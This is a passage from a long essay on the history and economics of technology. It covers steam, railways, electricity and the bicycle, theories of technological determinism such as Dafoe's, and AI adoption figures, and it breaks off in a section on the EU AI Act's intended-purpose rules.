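Growth accounting leaves out what users do with a technology beyond buying it. If a factory owner installs electric motors and then arranges his machines more efficiently, the extra output is not counted as part of electricity's contribution. Crafts argues that steam had few such side effects before 1850, because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power, and canals already served Birmingham and Manchester. The side effects may have been much larger after 1850, as smoother-running engines helped factories grow and steamships made trade cheaper. His figures for the later period are therefore best taken as steam's direct contribution, not its full effect.

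The formula may also overstate how much Britain's growth depended on steam. Without steam, people would have put some of the same money into water-wheels, canals or something else, and part of the growth would have happened anyway. The formula measures how much growth came through steam, not how much poorer Britain would have been without it.

### Railways and their substitutes

Robert Fogel tackled that harder question for the United States in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). He calculated a *social saving*, meaning the extra cost of moving the freight of 1890 by the next best method:

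$$\text{social saving} = (\text{cost per ton without railways} - \text{cost per ton by rail}) \times \text{tons carried}$$

Fogel worked out where engineers could have dug more canals. According to the figure that later economists take from his work, losing the railways would have cost the country about 2.7 per cent of its output. He regarded this kind of calculation as an upper limit because, without rail, farmers and merchants would have moved closer together or shipped fewer goods, and so avoided part of the cost.

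Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, which takes its title from Fogel's book, asked how the railways changed each county's *market access*. This is roughly the population of all other counties, with each one counting for less the more it costs to trade with. A new line in Ohio can therefore change the prospects of a county in Iowa that gets no new track. This helps with the old problem that companies built railways towards places that were going to prosper anyway. Donaldson and Hornbeck used farmland values to estimate the loss without railways at 3.2 per cent, close to Fogel's figure.

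Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, arrived at a much larger estimate by studying factories. In the census returns of the time, manufacturers in an average county spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of revenue. In a perfectly efficient economy, producers would have expanded until that gap closed, but high mark-ups and scarce credit kept it open. If a railway lets the factories in a county with $100,000 of revenue and $80,000 of costs sell to more people, and everything grows by a fifth, the surplus rises from $20,000 to $24,000 even though no factory has become more efficient. Across actual counties between 1860 and 1880, a one-standard-deviation larger rise in market access went with a 20 per cent larger surplus, and most of that came from this kind of expansion.

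Hornbeck and Rotemberg then used a model of the whole economy to estimate the national effect. With the population held at its 1890 level, they found that national productivity would have been 5.5 per cent lower without railways, on top of the 2.7 per cent in transport costs. The total is about three times Fogel's figure. In a version where fewer immigrants would have come, the loss rose to 27 per cent. That version assumes each worker stays as well off as before, which means much of the loss comes from a smaller population rather than lower living standards.

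Fogel and his successors disagree mainly about the rest of the economy. Fogel's sum is an upper limit only if no extra value is lost when trade shrinks. If factories were already too small, losing the railways would have made them even smaller, and freight costs would not reflect that loss. But the evidence that factories were too small depends on the census, and any expense that manufacturers forgot to report or were not asked about would look like a surplus.

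Hornbeck and Rotemberg also estimate that the railways returned 48 per cent a year on the money invested in them, counting benefits to everyone, and that the railway companies received only 7 per cent of this return. If that is roughly right, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's problem was severe for railways, because the people who decided whether to build them received little of the benefit.

### Doubts about the concept

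Richard Lipsey and two co-authors proposed four criteria for a general purpose technology: wide scope for improvement, many uses, use in many products and processes, and strong links with other technologies. They found that the water-wheel, the railway, the laser, the internet and even the factory system qualified. David and Wright, who support the concept, worried that it "may be getting out of hand" because they doubted that history was long enough for so many revolutions.

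Alexander Field, an economic historian, went further in *Does Economic History Need GPTs?* (2008) and doubted that the term "general purpose technology" helps historians explain anything they could not explain without it. His own work on productivity gives a reason for doubt. He estimates that total factor productivity in the American economy outside farming grew faster between 1929 and 1941 than in the 1920s, although factories had largely finished electrifying and productivity growth in manufacturing had slowed. He attributes the gains to many sources, including new highways and trucking, better-run railways, and advances in chemicals. If he is right, one of the best periods for American productivity growth did not depend on any single technology.

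Lipsey's list of general purpose technologies is so long that a decade of strong growth can always be credited to something on it. A defender could reply, for example, that trucks and highways come from the internal combustion engine, which is on the list.

The delay creates a similar difficulty, because the idea can explain both a rise in productivity soon after an invention and forty years without one, when the technology is said to be still spreading. It cannot be tested until somebody says how long the delay should last or what should be visible in the meantime. In factories, one visible sign was that a minority of firms had redesigned their plants and reported large gains years before the productivity surge of the 1920s. A technology with many users but no such firms would be a much weaker candidate for a general purpose technology.

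The concept of a general purpose technology is probably still worth keeping for the modest purpose of warning people against judging a technology by its first uses. The case of the motor and the line shaft supports that warning very well, but it gives less support to the idea that growth arrives in waves, each caused by one great invention.

### Larger changes than electricity

The highest estimates of the loss America would have suffered without railways are about 8 per cent if the population is held fixed and 27 per cent if it could shrink. Steam at its peak added about 0.4 percentage points to Britain's yearly growth. World output growth rose by far more, from about 0.3 per cent a year between 1500 and 1820 to around 3 per cent a year in the twentieth century, according to the economist Angus Maddison's estimates.

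Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, uses this difference in size to separate two claims about AI. The first is that AI is starting to become a general purpose technology, like electricity or the digital computer. Past examples led to broad economic, military and political change, but the change came gradually and at different times in different places because there were so many obstacles. The second is that AI could become something rarer, a revolutionary technology. If it eventually replaced human labour in most kinds of work, the closest comparisons would be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Many writers call AI with effects on that scale *transformative AI*.

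The distinction is useful because evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the other. A survey finding that most firms use AI would show that it is general purpose, but not that it can take over most work. Electric motors spread to nearly every factory without taking over most work.

The reasons for delay might also differ. In the factories, people had to work out new layouts, train staff and raise money, and they could do only so much at once. A machine that replaced people in most tasks would also do some of this work. We can therefore learn a good deal from the slow spread of electricity about AI that helps human workers, but much less about AI that replaces them. However, Garfinkel's second claim is conditional, and nothing in the history of steam or electricity makes the condition more likely to be met.

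One problem with the Industrial Revolution as a comparison is that, if Crafts is right, its most famous machine, the steam engine, added almost nothing to growth during its first seventy years. People's lives changed enormously, but the change came from textiles, iron, canals, coal, steam and much else, and no single invention started it.

### Electricity and national power

Governments tend to care more about how they compare with their rivals than about productivity itself. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) apply the idea of general purpose technologies to armies and navies. They expect the military effects to be spread over many uses, arrive late, and come partly through the civilian economy, as better factories produce more weapons.

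Electricity is a good example of this delay. In 1911 a magazine predicted that by 1950 armies would explode each other's ammunition with invisible electric currents and that guns would be obsolete. Armies and navies instead got searchlights, telephones, wireless, and instruments for aiming a battleship's guns. The United States Navy could have had radio in 1899 but took another fifteen years to make full use of it, partly because senior officers saw that it would weaken their authority on board.

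Some scholars, including Michael Horowitz and Daniel Drezner, expect civilian technologies of this kind to make strong and weak militaries more equal, because anybody can buy them. Ding and Dafoe think the opposite is more likely. A military that wants to use electricity everywhere needs many electricians, and they have to come from a civilian industry. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the American army earned about $40 a month but could have earned about $100 as a civilian.

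They test this by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian military was eager for electrical equipment. It had advanced electric mines, and in 1904 it became the first to jam an enemy's radio signals in battle. But Russia produced little electricity, had few trained engineers and imported critical components, which it could no longer get once war broke out. At Tannenberg in 1914, its armies had so little equipment and training for coded messages that the Germans could read their marching orders.

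Ding and Dafoe use submarines to argue that Russia did not lag behind Britain simply because it was poor and badly organised. Submarines also needed money and organisation, but only a small group of specialists, and Russia came much closer to Britain in this field. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the first one that could lay mines.

This comparison is clever but imperfect. Submarines of the time ran on electric motors under water, so Russian industry must have managed some of the electrical work. The defeat at Tannenberg also had other causes, including bad supply lines and generals who did not coordinate. And the comparison covers only one technology in two countries, a limitation that Ding and Dafoe partly acknowledge in their study.

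Ding extended the argument to economic power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks that a country's rise depends more on spreading a general purpose technology widely through ordinary firms than on dominating the newest industries, which most accounts emphasize. Spreading it requires training large numbers of competent engineers rather than a few brilliant ones, in his view. In the decades before 1914, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals, but the United States, which had machine tools in workshops of every kind, became the leading industrial economy. In the 1980s, Japan seemed about to overtake the United States because it led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but Japanese firms in general were slower to adopt computers. Ding and Dafoe calculate that between 2000 and 2005 the American rate of computer use was still nearly double Japan's.

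Each case has other possible explanations. The United States had a huge home market and plenty of coal and oil, and Japan had a banking crisis. Ding also chose the decisive technologies with hindsight, while a minister in 1890 would have had to guess that machine tools mattered more than dyes. Even so, his cases count against the common assumption that whoever invents a technology first gains most from it. For AI, they suggest that a country could have the best laboratories and still fall behind one whose hospitals, factories and offices learned to use good systems well.

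### Is AI following the same course?

Ding and Dafoe warn against confusing fast progress in a technology with fast adoption of it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on the same distinction when they treat AI as a normal technology. Figures from 2026 allow a rough comparison of adoption with results.

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026) cite the United States Census Bureau's regular survey of whether firms use AI. The share of firms that said they did rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that pace, it would reach half in nearly five more years. American factories took about twenty years to go from 5 to 50 per cent electric power, so AI seems to be spreading faster.

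However, the two measures differ in a way that makes AI adoption look faster by comparison. The electrical figure is a share of all the power in use. The Census figure counts a bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot the same as a bank that has rebuilt its whole lending department around AI. It resembles a count of factories with at least one electric motor, which would also have risen quickly.

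In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey asked companies about their use of AI and its results. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent were expanding their use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it had no obvious reason to play down the profits. But this share only measures how many companies reported an effect, and the effects could have grown a great deal at companies that already had one.

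The delay can be studied most closely in software, because programmers adopted AI early and leave records of their work. In results MIT Sloan published in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent. Software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

A large gain in one task can become a small gain overall. Suppose that writing code took 36 of every 100 hours that went into a release, and that deciding what to build, reviewing and testing took the rest. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the 36 hours become about 13, the total falls to 77, and the same people can produce 30 per cent more releases. The 36 hours are invented to produce this result, and more coding activity need not mean faster coding. But the pattern resembles that of the mill that replaced its steam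 engine with a motor and kept the shafts, and firms would need to reorganise the other 64 hours of work to gain much more.

The downloads are harder to explain by delay. The new programs may be worse, or people may already have about as much software as they want, and reorganising programmers' work would not change that. These figures do not show whether the effect is delayed or will stay small.

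The delay may be shorter for AI than it was for electricity. Most firms already own the computers and connections they need, and they can subscribe to an AI system without tearing down a building. AI systems also do a growing share of the work of improving AI, and might in time do some of the work of reorganising firms. But cheap equipment does not make habits, legal liability or staff training easier to change.

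New firms should provide better evidence. In the 1920s the largest gains came in plants designed around electric motors. If AI follows the same pattern, software companies founded since 2023 should produce more software that people use per programmer than older companies with the same tools, and the difference should grow. If the difference does not grow, weak demand will be a more likely explanation than delay.

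## Choice seen close up, constraint seen at scale

Social constructivists study a machine while people still disagree about what it should look like and what it is for, whereas most studies of how steam or electricity spread take the machine as given. Constructivists usually find that the machine could have turned out differently. Scholars who compare whole societies over centuries more often find that very different peoples ended up with much the same weapons, transport and bureaucracies. Dafoe argues in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that both findings can be right, and proposes a mechanism that would explain why.

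### The bicycle

The best-known constructivist study, Pinch and Bijker's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), is about the bicycle. It follows a rule from the sociology of science, which is to explain successes and failures in the same way. A historian who follows this rule cannot say that a design won because it worked better, since people at the time disagreed about what "better" meant.

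In the 1870s the standard bicycle was the high-wheeled Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. It also put him high above the ground and almost over the front axle, where a stone in the road could throw him on his head.

Pinch and Bijker begin by identifying *relevant social groups*, whose members attach the same meaning to the machine. The Ordinary's riders were "young men of means and nerve", who rode it for sport. Women were expected to use tricycles. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that riding a bicycle was not sinful in itself, and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Another group, the anti-cyclists, threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels.

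The groups saw the same machine differently, which constructivists call *interpretive flexibility*. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, in A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology, contrasts the "Unsafe machine" that women saw, which caught their skirts and threw them, with the "Macho machine" that young men used to impress women. The young men were attracted partly by the same danger that put women off.

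Each group had its own problems with the Ordinary, and each problem had several possible solutions. Some makers kept the general design but made it safer, as with the Xtraordinary of 1878 and the Facile of 1879. Lawson's Bicyclette, with its lower front wheel and a chain to the rear wheel, looks like the ancestor of the modern bicycle, but it failed commercially while some of the safer Ordinaries went on sale. A history that lists only the winning designs in order makes the rival designs look like oddities, but people in the 1880s did not see them that way. Some solutions were not technical. For example, the problem that women could not ride in skirts could be solved if people came to accept women in trousers.

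Pinch and Bijker describe the safety bicycle as the result of a gradual settlement from 1879 to 1898, rather than as an invention of 1884. By the end, everybody took it for granted that a bicycle had low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres. According to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of lecture notes on the study, Dunlop saw the air tyre as a cure for vibration, but few people liked it, and sporting cyclists did not mind vibration. They accepted the tyre, and the argument ended, once they found that it solved a different problem, how to go faster.

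Klein and Kleinman argue in *The Social Construction of Technology* that technical considerations leave several designs possible, so the resulting design could have been different. The bicycle study supports this well for 1879, when nobody was working toward the modern bicycle. It gives less support to the idea that a different design could have lasted. With a chain that turned the rear wheel twice for each turn of the pedals, a 30-inch wheel covered as much ground per turn of the pedals as a 60-inch wheel did on an Ordinary. Riders no longer had to choose between speed and safety, whatever those meant to them. Races also helped win people over to the air tyre, and race results are hard to reinterpret.

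Constructivists have criticised the method too. In *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, Rosen questions the ideas of stabilisation and relevant social groups, and doubts that the approach adequately addresses conflict between groups. He wants to add an account of the wider society in which people ride. An analyst who describes each group's meanings in detail can easily treat the groups as equals, even though a manufacturer had more power over the design than a woman in 1885, who could only write to a magazine.

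### Technologies in use

The historian David Edgerton makes a broader criticism that applies to constructivists and their opponents alike. Edgerton (1999), in *From innovation to use*, says that most historians of technology study innovation and treat it as the same thing as technology. Most people, however, meet a technology as users, often when it is already old. Shapin, in *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, reviews Edgerton's later book *The Shock of the Old* and highlights several claims, including that old and new technologies exist side by side and that the newest are seldom the most important. For example, people remember the tanks and dive-bombers of the German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, but it also took more than 600,000 horses.

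Edgerton's *Creole technologies and global histories* discusses parts of the world whose people are often told they have no technology of their own. He calls a technology *creole* when it gains a major new use far from where it originated. Corrugated iron, for example, began as a British industrial product and became a roofing material across much of the poor world.

A history of use makes it harder to name an age after an invention, since most people in the "air age" never boarded an aeroplane. It also gives a more modest picture of choice than the bicycle study does. A family has a real choice between thatch and corrugated iron, and may use the iron in ways its inventor never imagined, but has no say in what the traders sell or at what price.

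### Designs that settle an argument

The political theorist Langdon Winner accepts that people choose designs, but thinks a design can then govern other people. "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) describes two ways this happens. Sometimes a particular design settles a dispute. In the 1880s the McCormick reaper works in Chicago spent about half a million dollars on iron-moulding machines, which made worse castings at a higher cost than the skilled workers had. The company gave the machines up after three years, by which time it had used them to break the moulders' union. In other cases a technology requires a certain kind of authority, or at least fits it much better than other kinds. Winner's example is the atom bomb, which he thinks no country could keep safely without a strict chain of command.

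Winner's most famous example, the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, is also his most doubtful. Some of them leave as little as nine feet of headroom. Winner, following Robert Caro's biography of the planner Robert Moses, says that Moses had them built low to keep out buses, and so to keep poor and black New Yorkers from riding them to his new park at Jones Beach.

In 1999 the sociologist Bernward Joerges replied that buses were barred from the parkways anyway, that planners often built low bridges on such roads, and that people could reach the beach by other routes. That year Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper also pointed to a timetable for buses to Jones Beach. The historian Thomas Campanella later measured the bridges and found that those on Moses's Southern State Parkway were on average more than a foot lower than those on two comparable parkways north of the city, so they do seem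 to have been unusually low. The evidence for the motive is suggestive but thin, since it is mostly what one of Moses's aides told Caro decades later.

Winner's general point does not depend on the motive behind the bridges. A legislature could repeal a ban on buses in an afternoon, but it would still have to rebuild the bridges before buses could pass.

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, extended this thought from single objects to whole systems. He used the term *technological momentum* for the inertia that a system gains from sunk costs, standards, training and vested interests. He offered the concept as a middle way between constructivism and determinism. People can shape a system fairly easily when it is young, but it influences them more as it ages.

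London's electricity supply shows how much people could shape a young system. Hughes's *Networks of Power* (1983) compares it with Berlin and Chicago, where large companies supplied electricity from a few big stations. Engineers in all three cities had access to much the same equipment, but London's local authorities wanted to keep control of their own supply, so the city still had 65 electrical utilities using ten different frequencies in 1913.

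His best case of momentum is the German chemical firm BASF. It had learned to make ammonia at very high pressure, and expanded greatly during the First World War, when Germany needed ammonia for explosives. After the war it needed new work for its plants and highly specialised engineers. It used them to make wood alcohol and then petrol from coal, which cost far more than petrol made from oil. By 1933 BASF was part of a larger firm, IG Farben, which had invested heavily in the process. IG Farben signed a contract in which the new Nazi government guaranteed the price of the petrol.

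Hughes thought momentum could be overcome, but that this often took an outside shock, such as a jump in the price of oil. His account explains why an established system is hard to change, but not why separate societies would end up with similar systems. BASF's investments put no pressure on a firm or government with no stake in them.

### Dafoe's mechanism

Dafoe began by checking how scholars use the term "technological determinism". He took the twenty references that Google Scholar ranked highest for it in each of three leading journals on science, technology and society, 60 in all. Twenty-five of them judged determinism, and 19 of those (76 per cent) were critical. Because he searched the journals where constructivism is strongest, the figure shows how one field uses the term rather than what scholars in general believe. He prefers to apply the term to any theory that puts relatively more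 weight on technology's autonomy and its power to shape society, which makes Winner and Hughes mild determinists.

He next argues that what scholars find depends on the scale at which they look. Those who study one workshop over ten years see engineers arguing, investors backing out and users doing unexpected things, while those who study a continent over a thousand years see broad trends. The historian Thomas Misa had noticed this pattern in 1988. One explanation is that a book about a continent has no room for a quarrel in a workshop, so the trends in it look as though nobody decided anything. If that is the whole explanation, the constraint is an illusion created by the scale of the study.

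Dafoe thinks the constraint is real and explains it with a theory he calls *military–economic adaptationism*. At any time, groups organise their tools and work in different ways, for many reasons, and some of these ways give an advantage in war or trade. Groups with such an advantage tend to grow or conquer their neighbours, while the others tend to copy them, shrink or lose their independence. Eventually, most of the surviving societies have the tools and practices that helped societies survive, even if nobody wanted that outcome. For example, European armies could still choose whether to adopt the machine gun in the 1880s, and many officers disliked it, but every major army in Europe had it by 1914.

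This partly answers Leo Marx's complaint that people treat technology as an agent. In the case of the machine gun, the agents are generals, ministers and arms manufacturers, each under pressure from what the others are doing or might do.

The theory is a special case of what Dafoe calls *sociotechnical selectionism*, in which selection includes anything that helps some arrangements spread and others disappear. The tastes and interests of the groups in a constructivist study count as selection too, as when buyers chose among the bicycles of the 1880s. Military and economic competition differs from these other forms because a society cannot easily opt out of it. A cyclist could keep riding an Ordinary in 1900 and only look old-fashioned, but a state could not safely keep the army it had in 1800.

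### What slow selection looks like

A short calculation shows how both kinds of scholar could be right about the same process. Suppose that 1 per cent of societies have some advantageous practice, such as a standing army. The *odds* that a society has it are the share with it divided by the share without it, which gives 1 to 99. Now suppose that competition multiplies these odds by 1 + *s* in every period. For the practice to reach 99 per cent of societies, the odds have to rise to 99 to 1, which is an increase of 99 × 99, or 9,801 times. The number of periods this takes is

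$$t = \frac{\ln 9801}{\ln(1+s)}$$

For *s* = 0.02 the answer is about 464 periods, and for *s* = 0.10 it is about 96. If a period is a year, the slower case takes about as long as from Gutenberg's press to the First World War. If a period is a 25-year generation, even the faster case takes about 2,400 years.

A historian might study ten periods of the slower case, during which the share of societies with the practice rises from 10 per cent to about 12 per cent. She finds that some rulers adopted it because a cousin recommended it, others refused because it offended the priests, and a few gave it up. Her findings are true, and competition hardly appears in her sources. A colleague who compares the beginning of the 464 periods with the end finds that nearly every society adopted the practice.

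The sum assumes that the advantage stays the same, which is unlikely over centuries. Something that helps in one period, such as heavy cavalry, can become a burden in another. If *s* keeps changing sign, the practice may never take over, and there will be no long-term trend.

### Japan and the gun

Dafoe illustrates the theory with Japan, which went from fierce competition to very little and back again. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns there in 1543, during a long period of civil war. Japanese smiths soon copied them, and within a few decades the leading warlords were arming thousands of men with them. The Tokugawa family won control of the country in 1600 and destroyed its last serious rivals in 1615. Japan was then at peace for more than two centuries under a government that kept foreign contact to a minimum, and military technology barely changed. In 1853 Americans arrived in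 warships and demanded trade. The Tokugawa government fell in the civil war of 1868, and the new Meiji government built railways, conscripted an army, abolished samurai privileges and defeated Russia in 1905.

The popular version of the story goes further and says that Japan gave up the gun. That version comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English, who argued that the Japanese returned to the sword partly because they found it more honourable and beautiful. Perrin wanted to show readers in the nuclear age that a people could renounce an advanced weapon.

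Historians of Japan describe a less dramatic change. The government restricted who could make guns, and fewer were made, but there was no general renunciation. David Howell's "The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan" (2009) shows that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them to scare off or kill the boar and deer that ate their crops. The authorities registered these guns and treated them much like farm tools. Howell draws on the historian Tsukamoto Manabu, who found that in some places villagers had more guns than the local lord's soldiers did. Samurai schools also kept teaching gunnery.

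So the Japanese kept their guns but largely stopped improving them. Their matchlocks of 1850 were not much better than those of 1600, while European armies had gone from matchlocks to flintlocks and then to percussion caps. This considerably weakens Perrin's lesson but does little harm to Dafoe's theory, which predicts that weapons will improve more slowly where nobody is threatening anybody. It also removes a difficulty for Dafoe, because a theory about competition gives no particular reason to expect people to throw away a useful weapon just because they are at peace.

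The Tokugawa peace was a political achievement. Competition had slackened because the Tokugawa had won it and then worked hard to prevent it from starting again. Their government allowed each lord only one castle, made the lords spend much of their time in the capital, and banned the building of large ships.

The Meiji period is weaker support for the theory than it seems. China faced the same Western powers and lost a war to Britain in 1842, eleven years before the Americans reached Japan. It built modern arsenals and bought German battleships, but its fundamental economic reforms came about three decades after Japan's. The two countries responded quite differently to similar pressure, and the difference lasted long enough for Japan to defeat China in 1895. Historians explain it by factors such as institutions, education and the outlook of elites, which are the kinds of causes a close study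 would identify. Competition may make it likely that some country will adopt railways and rifles, without determining which country does so first or whether its old rulers survive.

### Agriculture, war and large societies

A theory about all countries has to be tested on many of them. Peter Turchin and colleagues tried to do this over a very long period in "Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity" (2022), using Seshat, a databank of what historians and archaeologists know about past societies, century by century. They measured a society's complexity by its size, its levels of hierarchy and the sophistication of its government.

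The researchers then took 17 possible causes from the main theories, covering such things as agriculture, religion, class divisions and war, and asked which of them, measured at one time, best predicted how complex a society would be later. They allowed for its earlier complexity and for influence from neighbours and cultural relatives. They compared more than 100,000 combinations of the 17. The best-supported one gave the main roles to productive agriculture and to military technology, above all the iron weapons and cavalry of the first millennium BC. (This was long before the stirrup reached Europe.)

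This is roughly what Dafoe would expect, and it is useful to know that war predicted well when tested against so many alternatives. But a factor that comes earlier and predicts well is not always the cause. A state that is about to become more complex for some other reason may first buy better weapons. The records are also very incomplete. In 2021 a team with many of the same members withdrew an earlier paper, on religion, after critics objected to how it had treated missing evidence in the same databank. The study of complexity does not necessarily share that error, but the withdrawal shows how much results can depend on how researchers fill the gaps.

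### International rivalry and the speed of adoption

Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* covers the last two centuries, for which records are better. It points out that most countries get most of their technology from abroad, and that the people who stand to lose from it usually lobby against it. A government has more reason to overrule them when it fears its rivals. Adoption should therefore speed up everywhere when power is more evenly spread among states, because more of them then have to worry about more possible opponents.

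To measure how concentrated power is, they use each state's share *π* of the world's military spending, soldiers, population, city-dwellers, energy use, and iron and steel. With *n* states,

$$\text{concentration} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum \pi^2 - \frac{1}{n}}{1 - \frac{1}{n}}}$$

Five equal states would score 0. If one of the five had 60 per cent of the total and the others had 10 per cent each, the score would be 0.5. The actual score averaged 0.28 between 1820 and 2008.

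Milner and Solstad combined this with records of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries. When concentration fell from 0.28 to 0.24, a typical change, the use of new technologies per person grew by about 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26. That difference was bigger than those made by typical changes in democracy, war or civil war, and it grew by about a fifth when they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little help against a foreign threat. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round.

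Two of their results fit the idea that constraint appears at scale. In the data for single countries and technologies, concentration and all the other factors together account for about 9 per cent of the variation in the speed of adoption. In the yearly averages for the whole world, concentration alone accounts for about 40 per cent. Whether Peru adopted telephones quickly in a given year depended mostly on other things, but many of those cancel out in a world average. Averaging makes the pattern easier to see, but it doesn't mean the pattern constrains Peru any more tightly.

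The study is less certain than its size suggests, because its more than 80,000 observations share only 188 yearly values of concentration. These values change slowly, so the evidence amounts to a few long swings, and anything else that rose and fell over the same decades could be the cause. For example, when Milner and Solstad allow for the average level of democracy in the world, the estimated effect of concentration in the world averages falls by about a third.

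The case study is Sweden's first railways. For more than 25 years, the Swedish parliament had rejected state funding for them, and private schemes had failed. Opponents said, among other things, that railways would spread cholera, and large landowners feared that industry would weaken their political position. After the Crimean War began in October 1853, parliament met in late November and soon voted for large public investment in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15 per cent of government revenue.

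The Swedish speeches are good evidence that fear of war could overcome opponents at home, but weaker evidence about the effect of concentration. Concentration had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845, which by Milner and Solstad's estimate would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. A nearby war between great powers probably mattered much more to the Swedes than the worldwide distribution of steel and soldiers.

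### How much room competition leaves

Even if competition does push societies in the way that Dafoe describes, it may push them only weakly. Chance matters a good deal when there are few competitors. Population geneticists have a formula for this, which one can borrow as a rough guide. Suppose that there are *N* states and that one of them has a new practice. In each period every state copies some state's practice, and it is slightly more likely, by a factor of 1 + *s*, to copy one that has the new practice. The probability that all of them end up with it is approximately

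$$P = \frac{1 - e^{-2s}}{1 - e^{-2Ns}}$$

With twenty states, a practice that starts in one of them and gives no advantage has a 5 per cent chance of taking over by luck. An advantage of 2 per cent raises this only to 7 per cent, and an advantage of 10 per cent raises it to 18. So even a fairly useful practice usually disappears. The odds are better among real governments, because they deliberately study their rivals and several may try the same idea. But a historian who finds that some arrangement survived in a group of twenty states should not assume it was the best one.

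Competition also selects for results, and several designs may produce the same result. In the 1960s the United States built nuclear reactors that used ordinary water, Canada built ones that used heavy water, and Britain built ones cooled by gas. All three types worked, so a country that needed electricity could still choose between reactors with different costs, risks and fuel supplies. Klein and Kleinman's point about underdetermined designs therefore holds even at the largest scale. Rivalry can explain why so many states wanted reliable electricity, but to explain a particular reactor one has to look at the committees and engineers involved.

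Some communities also live under the protection of others. The Old Order Amish in North America decide together which technologies to allow, and most of them do without cars and mains electricity. The Amish population has grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to around 400,000 today. They could hardly live this way as an independent state with hostile neighbours. The pressure that the theory describes falls mainly on whoever is responsible for defence, so people inside a secure country can have a great deal of freedom that its government lacks.

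Believing that a technology is unavoidable can produce some of the same behaviour as competition. Dotson (2015) studies how people come to see certain technologies as obligatory or unavoidable, and discusses the slogan "permissionless innovation", the idea that inventors should not have to ask for approval first. If ministers are convinced that a rival will build something whatever they do, they may build it first, even if the rival had no such plan. The outcome then looks like proof that they had no choice. A study that records only who adopted what, and when, cannot distinguish real pressure from a mistaken belief in it. That requires evidence of what the rival intended, which usually comes out much later, if at all.

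Rivals can also agree on limits. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Part of the reason is that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop the weapons from spreading. Milner and Solstad cite this as an example of collusion in a concentrated system, which is easier for two dominant powers than for ten equal ones. But both countries kept building their own weapons, and the limits they enforced on others also protected their lead. Dafoe's theory can accommodate such agreements because they reduce the competition on which it depends. The theory would be seriously challenged only if states often gave up decisive advantages while their rivals kept them, and examples of that are hard to find.

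## Governing AI as a tool with a purpose

Officials and judges usually ask what a machine is for, who made it, who was using it and whether it did its job safely. Rivalry between states plays little part in most law about machines. The maker of a hospital's infusion pump has to show that it delivers the stated dose, nurses learn to set it, and a court can decide who was at fault if a patient is harmed. Lawmakers who treat AI the same way regulate its uses and hold makers and users responsible. They rely on product standards and professional codes, and accept good performance at a stated task as evidence that a system is fit for sale.

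Governing AI as a tool with a purpose is the craft view in legal form. Heidegger and Jonas discussed *techne* explicitly, but the legislation and policy essays on AI described below do not appeal to it, so the comparison is an interpretation. It fits fairly well, because in Aristotle's ordering of the arts, too, someone outside the workshop decides what a product is for. A short Hoover Institution essay argues that AI's "fate and meaning will be derived from the uses that humans design".

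### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The main example is the European Union's AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It bans a few practices, puts strict duties on high-risk systems, requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and leaves most other AI alone.

The Act's definition of an AI system is too broad to separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Spam filters and programs that rank job applicants both meet that description. The Act separates them mainly by *intended purpose*, the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The *provider* is the company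 or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* is anyone who uses the system in their work.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that must pass an outside inspection under the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, as many medical devices must. Or its purpose may appear in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, check their training data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and reach a suitable level of accuracy. Deployers must follow the instructions and assign competent people to supervise the system.

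A small difference in purpose can change how a chatbot is regulated. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, describes two chatbots for officials who handle claims for care benefits. One answers legal questions about a particular person's claim, and it is high-risk because its answers influence the decision. The other only looks up facts, such as the claimant's age, so its provider can use an exemption for narrow procedural tasks. Both chatbots could run on the same model, and an official could easily type a legal question into the one meant for facts.

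### Why lawmakers added rules for general models

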